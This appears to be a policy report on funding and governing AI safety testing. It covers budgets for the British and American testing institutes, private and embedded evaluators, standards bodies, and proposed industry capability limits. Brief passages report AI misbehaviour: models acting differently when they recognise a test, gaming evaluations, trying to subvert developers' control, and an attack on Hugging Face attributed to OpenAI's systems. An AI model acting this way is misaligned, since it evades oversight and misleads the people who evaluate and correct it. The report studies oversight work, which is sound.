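- a dataset, which holds the tasks and usually the right answers
- a solver, which puts each task to the model and can give it tools or let it work as an agent
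- a scorer, which marks the result, either by a simple comparison or by having a second model grade a long answer

In the network example, the dataset describes the practice network and the secret string, the solver is the scaffold, and the scorer checks for the string. Inspect can run the model's commands inside a sealed-off environment, and it saves a log of each attempt. Researchers can run the same evaluation on another model with little new code.

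Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They think it could become the standard tool for public bodies, nonprofits, auditing firms and AI companies if the British government keeps paying for it. New firms could then enter the market more cheaply and hire people who already know the software. Testers who share an evaluation can also check each other's results, which is difficult when each has written a different scaffold.

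Free testing software doesn't provide biologists or private access to unreleased models. Institutes also have to keep their most sensitive tasks secret, partly because the tasks could help criminals and partly because a model that had been trained on the answers would get an undeserved score. A second model used to grade answers also makes mistakes, and all institutes that use the same grader will have the same errors in their results.

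Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. Inspect probably saves a small country a larger share of its institute's budget than it saves Britain, because writing such software costs about the same for an institute with ten staff as for one with a hundred.

### The British and American budgets

AISI's budget for the financial year 2025/26 was £66 million. In October 2025 DSIT (2025) planned £60 million for each of the next four years, which it described as enough "to maintain current operations". With inflation at 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy only as much as about £57 million in 2026/27.

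A year later the government changed its mind and announced an additional £120 million for AISI's testing and research and for developing technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the Budget of 28 October included this sum and a separate £40 million for a unit that will detect and respond to AI agents operating outside their intended controls. The Treasury announced the £120 million as a lump sum, but if AISI spent it evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, its budget would rise to £100 million a year.

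CAISI's budget is much smaller. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress directed at least $55 million to AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the centre. "Up to" $10 million of this was for the centre, according to the wording quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, so the centre had no guaranteed minimum.

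The table converts pounds at about $1.34, the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

| Institute and period | Amount | In dollars | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million | $88 million | Budget |
| AISI, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | $80 million a year | Plan of October 2025 |
| AISI, additional | £120 million in total | $161 million in total | Announced October 2026 |
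| CAISSI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| CAISSI, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | $20 million a year | House bill, passed in committee |
| CAISSI, same bill | $100 million a year | $100 million a year | Amendment, withdrawn |

On these figures, AISI's budget is eight to nine times CAISI's. If CAISI received only $8 million of its possible $10 million, the ratio would be about ten. If the additional money were spread over three years, the ratio would be about 13, unless Congress also spends more.

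The comparison is a little unfair to the United States because AISI's remit includes alignment research and research grants, while NIST does other AI measurement work outside the centre. AISI's $80 million is only about one and a half times the whole $55 million. But NIST's wider AI work doesn't give the centre more people to test new frontier models.

### The bill to put CAISSI into law

Like AISI, the American centre has no law establishing it. Jay Obernolte's bill, which the House science committee backed unanimously in June, would provide one and authorise spending of $20 million a year. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and could choose a smaller amount.

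According to Roll Call, Obernolte called the bill's figure "insufficient" for the centre's many duties and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but didn't want the number to endanger the bill.

The federal government could afford $100 million, which is about an eighth of one per cent of the $81.06 billion that the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends for the departments and agencies it covers. Congress has not yet agreed on final amounts for 2027. The government is running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27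 Appropriations Bills*.

CAISSI has problems that more money alone won't solve. In April 2026 it got a new director, who lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. ABC News reported in November that other staff had left and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. A specialist choosing between CAISSI and a private laboratory would consider these problems as well as the salary.

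### What $10 million, $20 million and $100 million would buy

A rough model shows how much difference the three American figures would make. All the prices in it are assumptions:

- A technical employee costs $250,000 a year, including pension and insurance. There is one other employee, at $150,000, for every three technical ones.
- An experiment with volunteers costs $1 million, as in the biology example.
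- A full test of one model covers four subjects, with 50 tasks in each and 20 attempts per task. At $50 an attempt, that is $200,000 in computing.
- Premises and security cost $1 million, $2 million and $8 million at the three budget levels.
- Whatever remains pays for advanced AI chips for the institute's own research, at $2.50 an hour. One chip running all year costs about $21,900.

| Yearly budget | Technical staff | Other staff | Experiments with volunteers | Full model tests | Research chips, running all year |
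|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 21 | 7 | 1 | 8 | About 5 |
| $20 million | 39 | 13 | 2 | 15 | About 60 |
| $100 million | 150 | 50 | 12 | 30 | About 1,300 |

With $10 million, the institute can test most of the important new models from a handful of companies. If three people need three weeks for each of four subjects, a full test takes 36 weeks of staff time, and eight tests a year occupy about six people full-time. The other 15 can build new tasks, improve the scaffolds, read about new kinds of attack and advise the rest of the government. They can also run one biology experiment a year. The institute's five chips are too few for much research that requires training a model or taking one apart.

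Doubling the budget roughly doubles the testing. It also makes the institute less vulnerable to losing staff, since with 21 technical staff across four subjects, two resignations can remove most of its expertise in one of them. With $100 million, the institute could run an experiment every month and study why models misbehave as well as how often. AISI's planned $80 million and 100 or more technical staff put it near this level.

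The results depend heavily on pay. If a technical employee costs $400,000, the staff budget in the $10 million case covers 14 instead of 21. Even at the pay of AISI's strategy post, which is about $94,000 with the pension contribution, 100 people would cost $9.4 million, leaving almost nothing for computing.

AI companies sometimes cover part of the computing bill. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government is putting in £100 million. A testing institute that accepted such credits could run many more attempts per task, but it would then rely on the companies it examines for both the models and the credits to test them.

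Obernolte's bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" that CAISSI could hire. He proposed removing the cap, conceded that the right number was unclear, and withdrew that amendment too. If the cap stayed low, much of a $100 million budget would have to go to contractors and computing, with too few staff experts to judge the quality of either.

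## The case for private evaluators and auditors

Public testing institutes such as AISI and CAISI are subject to government pay, hiring rules and changes of leadership. A private testing organisation can offer a researcher a market salary and a permanent contract within weeks, and a change of minister doesn't end its work. Supporters of private oversight therefore want such organisations to do much of the testing, and some would let them do part of the regulating too. But these organisations depend on the companies they examine for access, and sometimes for money.

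### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that AI companies should buy regulation from private suppliers. The system has four steps:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and leaves the method open.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits. Each develops its own methods, for example risk assessment software or a procedure for handling complaints.
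3. Every AI company that the law covers chooses one of them and pays for its services. The regulator then sets rules for the company and checks that it follows them.
4. The government monitors the results. A regulator that misses the target can lose its licence, and its clients then have to find another.

Hadfield and Clark expect competition between private regulators to produce cheaper and better methods. If one regulator requires a long weekly report and another collects the same information automatically, companies will move to the second. But the regulators don't compete on how safe their clients are, because the government sets the required level of safety for all of them. If it didn't, the easiest way for a regulator to win clients would be to require less of them.

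One country can start such a market alone. A private regulator licensed in both Britain and Japan could check a company against both countries' requirements in one inspection, without any agreement between the two governments. The idea has also attracted some people who dislike regulation. The updated version of Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) cites a 2024 essay by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had long wanted to leave AI to industry but now favoured a market in AI testing companies.

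Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work everywhere. Catastrophic risk is a hard case because the government has so few outcomes to count. Suppose five companies operate for three years without a catastrophe. If each has a yearly chance *p* of causing one, the probability of this clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁵, which is still 5 per cent when *p* is about 18 per cent. The government could therefore learn very little from the record about how well the private regulators were doing their job.

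The government could instead set targets for things that happen more often, such as near misses or failed safety tests. That works only if those measures track the real danger. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because researchers do not yet have a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score may only mean that training taught the model to game the test.

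### Voluntary certificates and compulsory checks

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would again license private bodies, but developers could choose whether to seek a certificate from one. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The private body could withdraw the certificate, and the government could withdraw the body's licence.

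How many developers would join depends on how much they fear those lawsuits. If certification costs $5 million a year, a company that expects to pay $20 million a year in such claims will join, but one that expects to pay $2 million won't. The protection may also leave victims uncompensated if the person who misused the model has no money. If the certificate was undeserved, the public loses both the safety check and the right to sue the developer.

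California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took a similar approach. The state would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits. The bill stalled in committee that year. Fathom, a nonprofit that supported the bill, promotes such bodies as "independent verification organisations".

The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, uses the same name, but it would make checks compulsory for the largest developers, so it is closer to Hadfield and Clark's design than to Ball's. It would also override state auditing duties, which means a system that a state set up now might not last long.

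In *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI*, Carvão, Atir and Ancheva (2025) propose combining private audits with standards that governments, companies and civil society groups write together. Auditors would award certificates at several levels, and certified companies could get quicker regulatory approval or temporary protection from liability. In 49 interviews with executives, policymakers and congressional staff, they found broad agreement that existing arrangements were inadequate but little on what should replace them. They concede that the audit market they describe did not exist at the time, and warn of "audit and process theater", in which auditors complete the paperwork without finding out much.

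### Evaluators who work inside the companies

AI companies have begun letting outsiders examine their work without any law requiring it, at first by testing models before deployment. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that independent teams tested GPT-5 for deception, laboratory planning and hacking, among other things.

Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, thinks that tests shortly before release come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is taking a test and behave better than usual. Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's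 systems, which arose much earlier in development than the version that outsiders normally see. (Apollo would gain work from the change it recommends, but the example is a good one.)

In September 2026, after details of that attack emerged, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks, although bank examiners can rely on a government's legal powers. SecureBio, which specialises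 in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes work with four organisations. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems during training.

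The table compares the terms described in EconoTimes, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it can see | What the company can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Material in preset sensitive categories; Anthropic decides what falls into them |
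| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model and records from one large training run | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |
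| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Confidential information; the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. OpenAI can ask its evaluators to delay publication, and it has tighter control over what they publish from conversations with its employees. Apollo, for example, may not publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can still tell readers about the refusal.

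Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Casual conversations can alert an evaluator to a problem nobody thought to put on the agenda. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

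Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave its main questions unanswered.

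### Deeper access, more redactions

METR's recent work suggests that evaluators with more access may have to omit more from their published reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. They saw only an internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing.

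METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two weeks later, and METR's staff had much deeper access for it. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is plausible, since the assessment was about how AI speeds up the company's research, but readers still have to take much of the argument on trust.

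METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Transluce has the same right, and will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Transluce's unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will read them. A government could go further by requiring the unredacted version to go to a secure public office.

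### When the client pays

Credit rating agencies are the standard example of how private oversight can fail. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the bond's seller usually chooses and pays the agency. An agency that is too strict can lose the business to a competitor. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the securities it had given that rating in 2006.

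Payment was only part of the problem with credit ratings. Financial rules required many investors to hold highly rated bonds, so sellers needed a top rating whether or not anyone trusted it. Ball's certificate would have the same weakness, because the legal protection it carries would make it valuable even if it were weak evidence of safety. METR's reports currently give a company no such protection, so they are useful to Anthropic only as long as people believe them.

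Anthropic pays Accenture, but it conceded when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that the fee probably matters little to the firm, though it may matter a great deal to the team that earns it.

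Evaluators that refuse fees from AI companies still receive other support from them. METR is funded mostly by donations and won't take money from AI companies or donations from frontier company employees, but it uses a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models. Transluce is working unpaid at OpenAI, which covers its computing and supplies its equipment. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which would have created a much closer financial tie, but Goodfire declined.

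Access can influence an evaluator even when no money changes hands, because an evaluator who writes a harsh report may not get to see the next model. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. The October terms, a month later, ruled out a veto over METR's findings, but METR still works at Anthropic by invitation.

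### Ways to loosen the tie

With pooled funding, companies pay into a common fund and an outside board hires the evaluators. If five companies each paid $20 million a year, the fund's annual income would equal the largest sum anyone has proposed for CAISSI. An evaluator would lose no funding by upsetting one contributor, as long as companies could not withhold their share. Philanthropy also keeps evaluators financially independent of the companies, and it requires no law, but it depends on donors staying interested.

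A third party, rather than the company, can also assign the evaluator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, which normally hired and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other teams to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

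The result is encouraging, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI system would resist control. And assignment can be hard to get through a legislature. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law only ordered a study and left the decision to the financial regulator, which never adopted the system.

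Accreditation addresses competence by having an official body check that an auditor has the right staff and methods. The body can later withdraw its approval. In a 2025 roadmap, the British government set out plans for a larger market in AI assurance, meaning private testing and auditing, and estimated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help to define requirements for work on critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service then certify firms that meet them. Public bodies would get a list of suitable suppliers, and small firms could show their certification to private clients.

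The roadmap includes an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new testing technology, equal to a sixth of AISI's budget for 2025/26. If each project cost £500,000, the fund would pay for 22 projects. That could give several young firms their first serious product, but the fund doesn't give them access to frontier models.

Insurance gives a private inspector a reason to be strict, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped fund an electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. An AI insurer could require an audit and charge careless developers higher premiums. This should work best for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from faulty chatbots, because the insurer can learn from past claims.

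Insurance works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $1 million. The insurer's premium and its incentive to prevent the disaster will therefore reflect only a thousandth of the harm.

### Who checks the private regulators

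All these arrangements need somebody to oversee the evaluators, whether by licensing them, assigning them or noticing when they have become too lenient. Suppose leniency earns a private regulator an extra $4 million a year in fees, and its licence is worth $40 million to it. Leniency is then profitable unless it carries a yearly chance of more than 10 per cent of losing the licence. A government that can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one is unlikely to catch leniency that often.

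The government also has to be willing to act against a private regulator. With only a handful of frontier developers as customers, the market may support just two or three private regulators, and closing one could leave its clients without a suitable replacement. American prosecutors faced a similar problem with the accounting firm KPMG in 2005. They settled the case without a trial, amid fears that an indictment would destroy the firm and reduce the four big accounting firms to three.

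A public supervisor can still be much smaller than an institute that does all the testing itself. Under the earlier assumptions, 30 full model tests a year need more than 20 people. If private evaluators ran those tests and the government repeated one randomly chosen subject of the four in each test, the government would need about six people. Even an institute with a budget of $10 million a year could manage that, as long as the licensing law gave its staff the same access to the models as the private evaluators.

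## The case for voluntary standards and agreements among companies

An auditor needs a stated requirement to check a company against. A law or a technical standard can supply one. A technical standard is an agreed document on how to measure, build or manage something. Committees of engineers, companies and public bodies can write standards without waiting for a legislature. Supporters want this work to start early, partly because a later law can refer to a standard that companies already use. Companies can also make agreements directly with each other, which is quicker, but antitrust law limits what they may agree on.

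### How committees write a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international computing standards together, and a joint committee called SC 42 handles AI. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country. A standard usually takes about three years to develop.

1. Proposal: a national body suggests a topic, and the others vote on it for up to 12 weeks. It normally needs a two-thirds majority and about five countries willing to send experts.
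2. Drafting: a working group of those experts writes the text, often for a year or more.
3. Comment: the countries on the committee send in objections over two to four months, and the working group answers each one. This stage may have to be repeated.
4. Consensus: all the national bodies vote on the full draft over 12 weeks, after consulting people at home. If the working group then makes technical changes, a final vote takes another eight weeks.
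5. Publication, usually within a couple of months.
6. Revision: the committee reviews the standard at least every five years and can confirm, change or withdraw it.

Consensus here means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, even if not everybody agrees. A determined minority can therefore delay a text for months.

ISO and IEC do not pay experts, so the experts' employers cover their time and travel. Some national bodies also charge for a place on the committee that decides the country's position. In a hypothetical case, an expert who spends 40 days a year on a standard at $1,200 a day, and makes two trips a year at $4,000 each, would cost the employer $56,000 a year, or $168,000 over three years. A frontier company can easily afford that, but a consumer group might have to cut a staff position.

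Because NIST is a government agency, it can publish guidance after a round of public comment, without an international vote. It has also begun writing "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with public comment and then offers to standards committees. These should shorten the drafting stage.

Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write standards for 34 countries. The national standards bodies in those countries must then withdraw any of their own standards that conflict with the European ones. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act.

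| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation finds and reduces AI risks | Published January 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Published December 2023; auditors issue certificates |
| NIST's practices for benchmark evaluations | How to run and report automated tests of language models | Draft for comment, January 2026 |
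| CEN and CENELEC's prEN 18286 | Quality management under the EU AI Act | Draft in public enquiry from October 2025 |
| CEN and CENELEC's other AI Act standards | Risk management, data, cybersecurity and other subjects | Planned for the last quarter of 2026 |

Most of these documents concern how a company organises its work. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, which means an auditor found that the company had suitable procedures for managing AI. The certificate doesn't show that the company's models are safe. Standards for testing models are less advanced because researchers still disagree about how to test them.

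### One requirement from draft to use

Suppose a working group wants developers to document their model evaluations so that buyers can compare them.

The first draft of the standard reads "The developer shall document the evaluation", and a company could satisfy it with one paragraph. An expert from a testing institute points out that a result means little without the exact version of the model, the number of attempts, the spending limit, the tools the model had, and whether its safeguards were on. The second draft requires the developer to document all of these.

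A large developer then objects that its tools are a trade secret. A small one says it can't afford to store a record of every attempt, and a university researcher wants all the records published. Much of the argument is about whether to write "shall", which marks a requirement in a standard, or "should", which marks only a recommendation. As a compromise, the group agrees that developers shall publish the numbers and keep a random sample of the records for an auditor, and that they should describe the tools in general terms.

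After the standard is published, a hospital writes it into a contract for a medical chatbot. Two sellers each report that their chatbot gave no dangerous advice about drug doses in testing. Their documents show that one ran 20 tests and the other 1,000. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14 per cent for the first chatbot, but only 0.3 per cent for the second. Without the standard, the hospital would probably not have known how many tests each seller had run.

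An auditor later finds that several sellers test one version of a chatbot and deliver another. When the committee next revises the standard, it adds a requirement to repeat the main tests after every major update.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

When a hospital writes a voluntary standard into a purchase contract, the standard becomes binding on the seller, even though no law requires anyone to follow it. Governments can do the same on a larger scale because they buy a great deal of software.

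The US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification is a good precedent, though its slow progress is not encouraging. In 2015 NIST published a list of security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information. A contract clause required them to meet these requirements by the end of 2017, but contractors assessed their own compliance. One contractor, MORSECORP, scored itself 104 out of 110, and an outside consultant later scored it at −142. The firm paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle allegations that it had made false claims to the government.

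The department started designing a system of outside assessment in 2019 and simplified it two years later after complaints about the cost. A rule putting it into new contracts took effect in November 2025. For the first year, most contractors could still assess themselves. The schedule called for outside certificates in many contracts from November 2026, which were estimated to cost a small firm just over $100,000. It took about two years for NIST's list to become a contractual duty, and another nine for outside checks of compliance to become routine.

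AI may follow the same route faster, since the system of assessors already exists. The defence policy act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence department to write a security framework for the AI it buys, building on existing schemes such as this one. But a purchasing rule applies only to companies that want the contract, and a frontier developer with many private customers can turn the contract down.

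Grant conditions can cover work that the grant doesn't fund. American universities that take money from the National Institutes of Health for certain genetic research have to follow the agency's safety guidelines in all such research they host, including work funded by private donors. A funder of AI research could impose a similar condition on how laboratories test and store dangerous models.

Courts may also use a standard when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. Someone injured by an AI system could point to a test that the standard recommends and the developer skipped. Following usual industry practice isn't a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, though most other tugs had none either. Some legislatures offer more certainty.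 A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a defence to companies that substantially follow NIST's framework for generative AI.

The EU has the most direct method. Once the Commission accepts a European standard and lists it in the EU's *Official Journal*, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. A company may choose another approach, but it must then show that this approach meets the law, and few will want to pay lawyers to do that. The standards the Commission has requested mostly concern high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice until a standard for them exists.

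### Are standards too slow, and do large companies control them?

A standard proposed in December 2023 would be coming out about now. Frontier models then mainly answered questions, but they now carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, so a detailed test from 2023 would be nearly useless.

The documentation rule in the example would have lasted longer, because the number of attempts and the model version matter however capable the model is. Committees can therefore standardise how companies report tests and leave the tests themselves to institutes and evaluators, who can replace them in weeks. Committees can also publish lighter documents, such as technical specifications or workshop agreements, which need fewer votes.

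Speed matters more when a law depends on the standards. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, partly because companies had no standards to follow. CEN and CENELEC had agreed in October to let drafts skip the final vote if they did well enough in the public enquiry. Skipping the vote saves several months but removes a chance to catch mistakes.

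The complaint about large companies is harder to answer. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European AI committee worked for companies or consultancies. A multinational can also place employees in the delegations of several countries.

Companies may go to great lengths to keep a competing product out of a standard. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a fire safety association was about to approve plastic conduit. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988, eight years after the vote, the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict that a plastic conduit maker had won against one of the steel conduit makers, Allied Tube.

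Companies need to take part in setting standards, because they know how frontier models work and what a test costs. The practical answer is to pay for other people to join them. At the invented price above, ten seats for academics and consumer groups would cost $560,000 a year, about 6 per cent of CAISSI's budget. The EU already funds groups that represent consumers, workers and small firms, although these groups can only comment on drafts, not vote on them.

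### What companies already share

Companies can bypass the committees and agree on a method among themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats, and worrying new capabilities. For example, if one company finds a trick that gets past the safeguards on several models, it can warn the others before criminals use it.

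The Frontier Model Forum also publishes technical guidance. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes several kinds of test, including simulations of a whole threat, such as biology experiments with volunteers. It also describes how developers name dangerous capabilities in advance and connect test results to decisions about releasing a model.

This kind of cooperation passes the test for starting alone almost as easily as a testing institute does. Members give up little by sending a warning, and each may need one someday. But members decide what to share, and outsiders have no good way to find out what the members leave out.

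### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a broader voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord contains four steps. These include adopting "robust internal controls", having an independent external auditor check whether the controls work, and having a board committee review the auditors' reports. The accord also covers protections against AI systems getting into places they shouldn't, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

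Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. The White House has since formally established the force and asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks, according to ABC News.

The accord could be useful even without government monitoring. A board committee that receives a bad audit can't later claim that nobody warned it, and a company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't get one may face a complaint for deceiving its customers. Some signatories were already following parts of the accord, so the main gain would be to bring the others up to their level.

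"Robust" has no agreed meaning, so an auditor cannot check whether a company's controls are robust in general, but can check whether the company kept the records that a standard lists. Rugaber and colleagues quote Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. According to the accord's text, legislators may later turn the steps into law. If they do, they will need the kind of definitions that standards committees write.

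### Proposals for agreed limits

Neither the Forum nor the accord calls for a company to hold back a model because it is too capable. In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei urged the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Agreeing on the details has been harder. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman took OpenAI's employees through three proposals the industry had discussed.

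On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They argue that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind, and say that OpenAI's pause in training in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

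They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, following Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of writing. If the model gives probability *p*₁ to the first word of a test text, *p*₂ to the second and so on up to *N* words, its loss is

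*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words every time. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would be a number that companies agree not to go below.

Perplexity has some advantages for this purpose because it is a single number, it doesn't depend on how skilled the testers are at getting the most out of a model, and developers already measure it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it is a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who considers it much better than counting computing power, because much recent progress comes from using the same amount more efficiently.

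Companies would still need a standard before they could compare scores. Models process text in pieces that are often shorter than a word, and each company splits text differently. A model that uses smaller pieces can get a lower perplexity per piece without being better. The companies would have to agree on the test text and the unit for measuring perplexity, and keep the text out of their training data.

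### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures, publishes Anthropic's own loss figures and offers to collaborate, but lists three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes these drawbacks with examples.

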